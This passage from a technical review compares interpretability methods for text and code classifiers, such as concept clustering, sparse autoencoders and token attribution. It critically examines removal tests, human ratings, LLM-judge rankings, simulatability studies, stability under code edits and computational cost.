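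Elsewhere, the study describes the concept vector as an average of the assigned tokens' representations. If those are the original activations, there is no mismatch. The large effects in BERT and RoBERTa also suggest that the vectors were well aligned with the activations, but the published formulas don't establish whether there was a mismatch.

### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

The same study reports that removing codebook concepts had a much larger effect than removing those from a sparse autoencoder. On Qwen, removing codebook concepts changed confidence by 0.444 for news and 0.296 for film reviews, compared with 0.338 and 0.058 for the autoencoder. However, for the autoencoder, the researchers assigned each token to its most active feature, averaged the original activations of all tokens with the same top feature, and projected out that average instead of the feature's own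 direction.

This matches the codebook's format, but it turns the autoencoder into a clustering method and discards its main advantage, which is using several features per token. The average also contains whatever else the tokens share, so removing it doesn't test the feature itself.

The researchers also ran a more direct test, in which they set the most active features to zero, decoded the result into an activation and let the model continue. The table gives the change in confidence on Qwen, with the share of changed predictions in brackets:

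| Texts | Codebook | Average for the top feature | Top feature set to zero | Top five features set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.444 (60.5%) | 0.338 (38.8%) | 0.030 (0.6%) | 0.207 (20.9%) |
| Toxic comments | 0.304 (56.8%) | 0.093 (10.7%) | 0.103 (1.5%) | 0.327 (28.4%) |
| Film reviews | 0.296 (44.2%) | 0.058 (2.1%) | 0.043 (3.3%) | 0.062 (2.9%) |

The codebook still changed the most predictions on all three datasets, though on toxic comments the top five features had a slightly larger effect on confidence. But in the direct test on news with Gemma, a different model, setting one autoencoder feature to zero changed confidence by 0.197, more than the 0.180 for the codebook and the 0.021 for the averaged vector. The removal method therefore mattered more than the choice between an autoencoder and a codebook.

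Even the direct test isn't fully fair, because the edits differ in size. Setting a feature to zero removes one term of a sum, while projecting out an average can remove most of an activation. Decoding also introduces errors. A fairer comparison would match the size of the edits and include a run that decodes the activation without setting any feature to zero.

The codebook's figures for Qwen are also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. In this experiment, removing the codebook's concepts changes 60.5% of predictions on news and 44.2% on film reviews. In the comparison with K-means, removing them changes only 19.6% on news and 8.3% on film reviews. The two experiments must differ in some important setting, such as the layer or the version of Qwen, so their figures shouldn't be combined.

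### Words and concepts on one scale

None of these three concept-removal studies also deletes the words that token attribution highlights from the same texts and reports both effects on one scale, so their results can't show whether clusters or token attributions are more faithful. Comparing the 44% of sentiment labels that changed in LACOAT's test with a comprehensiveness score from another paper would be meaningless, because the models, texts, measures and edit sizes would all differ.

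A researcher could compare the two methods directly. For each text, they could delete the highlighted word and measure how much the predicted label's probability dropped and how far the classification token's activation moved. They could then move the original activation the same distance against the concept's direction and measure the drop in probability again. Random words and other clusters of the same class would serve as controls.

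The two edits would still test different claims. Deleting "trump" from a sentence shows whether the word mattered, whatever sense the model gave it. LACOAT's distinctive claim is that the model used a word in a particular sense. Removing a concept from the classification token in the last layer doesn't test this either, because it shows only whether that concept's direction mattered, whichever words contributed to it. Testing the claim would require removing the concept from the activation of "trump" itself in a middle layer, leaving the other tokens alone, and running the remaining layers.

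## What people learn from each kind of explanation, and what it costs

Removal tests measure how the contents of an explanation affect the model, but don't involve a reader. To find out what readers gain, researchers have asked people to rate explanations, asked language models to rank them, and tested whether an explanation makes a model's outputs easier to predict.

### One token or its cluster

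Sharma and colleagues studied whether clusters help people understand a model that recognises programming languages. Three researchers with programming experience looked at code snippets. For each one they saw the prediction, the token with the highest integrated gradients score, a word cloud of that token's cluster, and a language model's description of the cluster. They then answered two questions:

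| Question | Yes | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the token by itself indicate the language? | 24.3% | 0.577 |
| Does the information about the cluster help with the prediction? | 48.6% | 0.525 |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The token had to be enough on its own, whereas the cluster only had to help.

A more useful figure is how often the cluster helped when the token was not enough. In the main text, Sharma and colleagues report this as an additional 37.0% of all cases. In the appendix, they report it as 37.0% of the cases where the token was not enough, which would be 28.0% of all cases.

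| Outcome | If 37.0% refers to all cases | If it refers to cases with an insufficient token |
|---|---|---|
| Token sufficient | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| Only the cluster helped | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| Neither helped | 38.7% | 47.7% |

The improvement of 37 percentage points mentioned in the abstract fits the middle column. On that reading, the cluster helped about equally often whether or not the token was sufficient (48% and 49%). On the other reading, it helped with 85% of the sufficient tokens but only 37% of the insufficient ones, where people needed it more. On either reading, at least 38.7% of the predictions remained unexplained.

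The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the cluster, because the annotators saw the generated description at the same time. The description covered whether the cluster helps to predict the language, which is almost the question the annotators had to answer, so some may simply have agreed with it. Showing one group only the word cloud, and another a description of a randomly chosen cluster, would separate the two effects.

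Token attribution was also at a disadvantage, because the annotators judged only the highest-scoring token. Integrated gradients scores every token, and a reader who saw both "<" and "?" highlighted would recognise a PHP tag without seeing a cluster.

### How people rated LACOAT

Yu and colleagues asked four annotators to assess LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, 28 of them correct and 22 wrong. The table gives the number of positive answers after combining the four annotators' judgements:

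| Judgement | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster is relevant | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| The cluster helps in understanding the prediction | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| The generated description helps | 16 | 1 | 17 |

The clusters helped the annotators much more than ChatGPT's descriptions did. In 29 cases the description made no difference, and in four it hindered them. This makes it less likely that the descriptions account for most of the benefit in the programming-language study, although the two prompts differed. The description helped in only one of the 22 cases where the model was wrong, which is probably when a reader most needs an explanation.

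All these answers are the annotators' own impressions, and nobody tested what they understood. An annotator who sees a negative prediction and a cluster of negative reviews may find the cluster helpful without learning anything beyond the predicted label.

Yu and colleagues also compared LACOAT with integrated gradients and COCKATIEL. COCKATIEL looks for concepts as directions in activation space. It presents each concept through example texts with the important words highlighted, according to Poché, Jacovi and colleagues in *ConSim* (2025).

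Four evaluators gave each of the three explanations a score from 1 to 3, for a total of 400 annotations. LACOAT was rated as good as or better than both alternatives in 89% of samples when the evaluators' scores were averaged, and in 72% to 87% of samples for individual evaluators.

Ties count in LACOAT's favour here. An evaluator who gave every explanation the same score would put LACOAT at 100%, and the other two methods as well. Even if an evaluator chose every score at random, LACOAT would equal or beat both alternatives with a probability of

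$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 1\right] = \frac{14}{27} \approx 52\%$$

All four evaluators were well above this, so they probably preferred LACOAT. But the 89% does not measure how often LACOAT was strictly better. Agreement with the combined ranking was only fair (kappa 0.37).

### Language models as judges

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* used three language models (Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek) as judges to rank concepts from the codebook, hierarchical clustering and K-means. Each judge ranked the concepts for 50 texts in each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, for a total of 1,800 rankings. The researchers used the majority's rank for each text and dropped texts without a majority.

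The codebook had the best average rank in eight combinations, hierarchical clustering in three and K-means in one. Several of the codebook's leads were narrow. For Qwen on news, the average ranks were 2.00 for the codebook, 2.05 for K-means and 2.07 for hierarchical clustering, and the codebook's result varied by about 0.06 between training runs. K-means was clearly best for Llama on news, with an average rank of 1.19 against 1.91 and 2.08 for the other two methods, but the judges agreed least in that combination.

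The researchers state in the main text that the judges received both the true and the predicted label, while the prompt in the appendix contains only the predicted label. Either way, the judges could assess how well a concept fit the text and the predicted label, but they had no information about how the model arrived at that label, so the ranking measures plausibility.

The judges were also prompted to prefer concepts that match the specific topic of the text. In one example, the model classed a report about a slowing economy and rising oil prices as business news. The codebook's concept was about oil prices and economic growth, while hierarchical clustering produced a broader one about jobless claims and factory output. A judge following the prompt should prefer the codebook's concept, but the broader one is more faithful if the model classes any text with economic vocabulary as business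 news.

The prompt template also has a field for each method's name. Unless the researchers filled it with neutral names, the judges could tell which method produced which concept.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. It gives a more objective measure than ratings, because each guess is either right or wrong. If the person, or simulator, guesses $\hat{y}_i$ for text $\mathbf{x}_i$ and the model's output is $f(\mathbf{x}_i)$, the score is

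$$\text{simulatability} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = f(\mathbf{x}_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Poché and colleagues used language models as simulators because studies with enough people to compare many methods would be too expensive. Their procedure has three phases:

1. The simulator gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
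2. It sees 20 texts with the model's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the model's outputs for 20 new texts without any explanations.

Withholding explanations in the last phase means the simulator has to learn something about the model that carries over to new texts. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would reveal the model's errors if its highlights appeared on the test texts. The model had misclassified half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always gives the correct label scores only about 50%.

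The concepts in this study were directions found by methods such as sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation, so the study provides only indirect evidence about clusters. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first overall, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation.

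This ranking combines results from two settings. When the simulator was given real class names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini solved the classification task without using the concepts. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. They caution that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

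### Concepts against token attributions

A follow-up study, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), added written justifications and token attributions from LIME, which estimates scores by altering the text and observing the output. The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

With real class names, both concepts and attributions improved Qwen's predictions by a statistically significant amount, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. Results were similar for Gemma and Phi-4, with the clearest gains from concepts, but the pattern reversed for Llama.

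The slight advantage for concepts may have come from the format of the prompts. All the concept prompts included an overview of which concepts matter for each class, whereas the attribution prompt contained only word scores for individual examples. Adding a list of the highest-scoring words for each class to the attribution prompt would make the comparison fairer.

The simulators also scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task and the class names, with no information about the model. The model had misclassified half the texts, so a simulator scoring 0.7 must have predicted at least (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 40% of the model's errors. Presumably the simulators and the model often misread the same ambiguous texts. On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label nearly every time whatever the prompt contained, so they almost never predicted the model's mistakes.

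The quality of the concepts made surprisingly little difference to the scores. For a model that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept for dentists with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class, yet both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge of the task was less useful.

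Hiding the class names also lets an explanation score highly just by revealing which class is which. Poché and colleagues tested a trivial explanation in which each concept is the name of a class, so the simulator can match "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the model works. Clusters and token attributions could score highly in the same way, for instance by highlighting "surgery" in texts from Class_0.

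Explanations may still be useful despite these results. All four simulators were small and answered without reasoning first. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, and people may use explanations differently from language models.

A better test of what clusters add would be to have people predict the effect of an edit. One group could see only that "<" was important, while another could also see its cluster. Both would then predict whether the model's answer changes when someone removes a comparison or a PHP tag. If the cluster shows how the model treats "<", the second group should do better.

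### Stability under harmless edits

An explanation is hard to trust if it changes when someone renames a variable. Sharma and colleagues measure this for clusters with a sensitivity index, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity before and after an edit.

The average similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an index of 0.288, averaged over 14 comparisons. Three of these involve models with further training instead of edited code. The other 11, which use edited code, average 0.31. One of those edits, which substitutes standard names for identifiers, has an index of exactly 0 and may have left the code unchanged. Without it, the average is 0.34.

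Renaming variables gave a change of 0.32, inserting statements that do nothing gave 0.42, and reordering statements gave 0.47, the highest value for any edit. For clusters of equal size, 0.47 means that about 69% of the members stay together. Some of that change might be appropriate, because reordering is harmless only if no statement depends on an earlier one.

Part of the instability may come from the random starting centroids of K-means. Running it twice on the unedited code would show how much.

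Sharma and colleagues write that token attributions often fluctuate under such edits, but did not measure this, so their results can't show that clusters are more stable. To compare the two, a researcher could rank each snippet's tokens by attribution score before and after renaming and calculate how well the rankings agree. The researcher could then check whether the explanation still refers to the same cluster. Even perfectly stable clusters would not make LACOAT stable, because it uses attribution to choose which tokens to look up.

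### What each explanation costs

Token attribution needs no preparation, but every new text requires more computation. Yu and colleagues used 500 steps for integrated gradients, so explaining 1,000 texts takes 500,000 gradient computations. Before clustering can explain a text, researchers must find a suitable corpus, record the activations of every token in it, cluster them and usually label the clusters. After that, assigning a new activation to one of 400 clusters takes about 300,000 multiplications for BERT, far fewer than running the model takes.

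Preparation time depends heavily on the algorithm. In the codebook study, K-means took about 7 minutes for 500,000 tokens, and the codebook method took about 9. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens and needed far more memory.

Sharma and colleagues needed about 6 GPU hours per run to extract and cluster the activations of their two smaller models, and 44 for the largest. Their reported experiments took about 100 GPU hours, but the exploratory runs, including trials of different values of $K$, took much more. Labelling adds further work, because 350 clusters in each of 12 layers makes 4,200 clusters to name. LACOAT avoids naming them all in advance by generating a description only when an explanation needs one.

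The preparation also has to be repeated whenever the model changes, since further training can reorganise the upper layers.

LACOAT always costs more than integrated gradients alone because it includes integrated gradients. A cluster explanation can be cheaper in the long run only if it skips that step, for example by looking up the classification token in the last layer. Let $C$ be the preparation time, $g$ the time to attribute one text and $f$ the time to run the model and look up a cluster. Clustering then takes less time in total after

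$$n = \frac{C}{g - f}$$

texts. If preparation takes 6 hours, attribution 1 second and a lookup 0.01 seconds, this is about 21,800 texts. These times are only an illustration, and they leave out labelling. The cheaper explanation also gives up the information about which words mattered.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | Main cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words in this text may have driven the prediction? | Integrated gradients | Many gradient computations per text | Scores depend on the baseline and don't show a word's sense |
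| The same, without access to the model's interior | Shapley values | Many model outputs per text | Scores depend on how the method represents missing words |
| What happens if this word changes? | Editing the text and running the model again | One run per edit | The edited text may be unnatural |
| Which distinctions does a layer make? | K-means, or Ward's method for a tree of clusters | A corpus, clustering and labelling | The model may not use them |
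| Does a layer contain a property that someone has already named? | A probing classifier | Labelled examples | The model may not use the property |
| In what sense did the model take an important word? | LACOAT with clusters from a middle layer | Clustering beforehand, attribution for each text | The word or the cluster may be the wrong one |
| Which properties does one token combine? | A sparse autoencoder | Training a large dictionary | Features can split or absorb one another |
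| Does the model rely on a concept? | A removal test that controls for the class | Several model runs per text | Large edits can change a prediction for other reasons |
| Does an explanation help people predict the model? | A simulation study with new texts and a group that sees no explanation | Many participants | People may solve the task without using the explanation |
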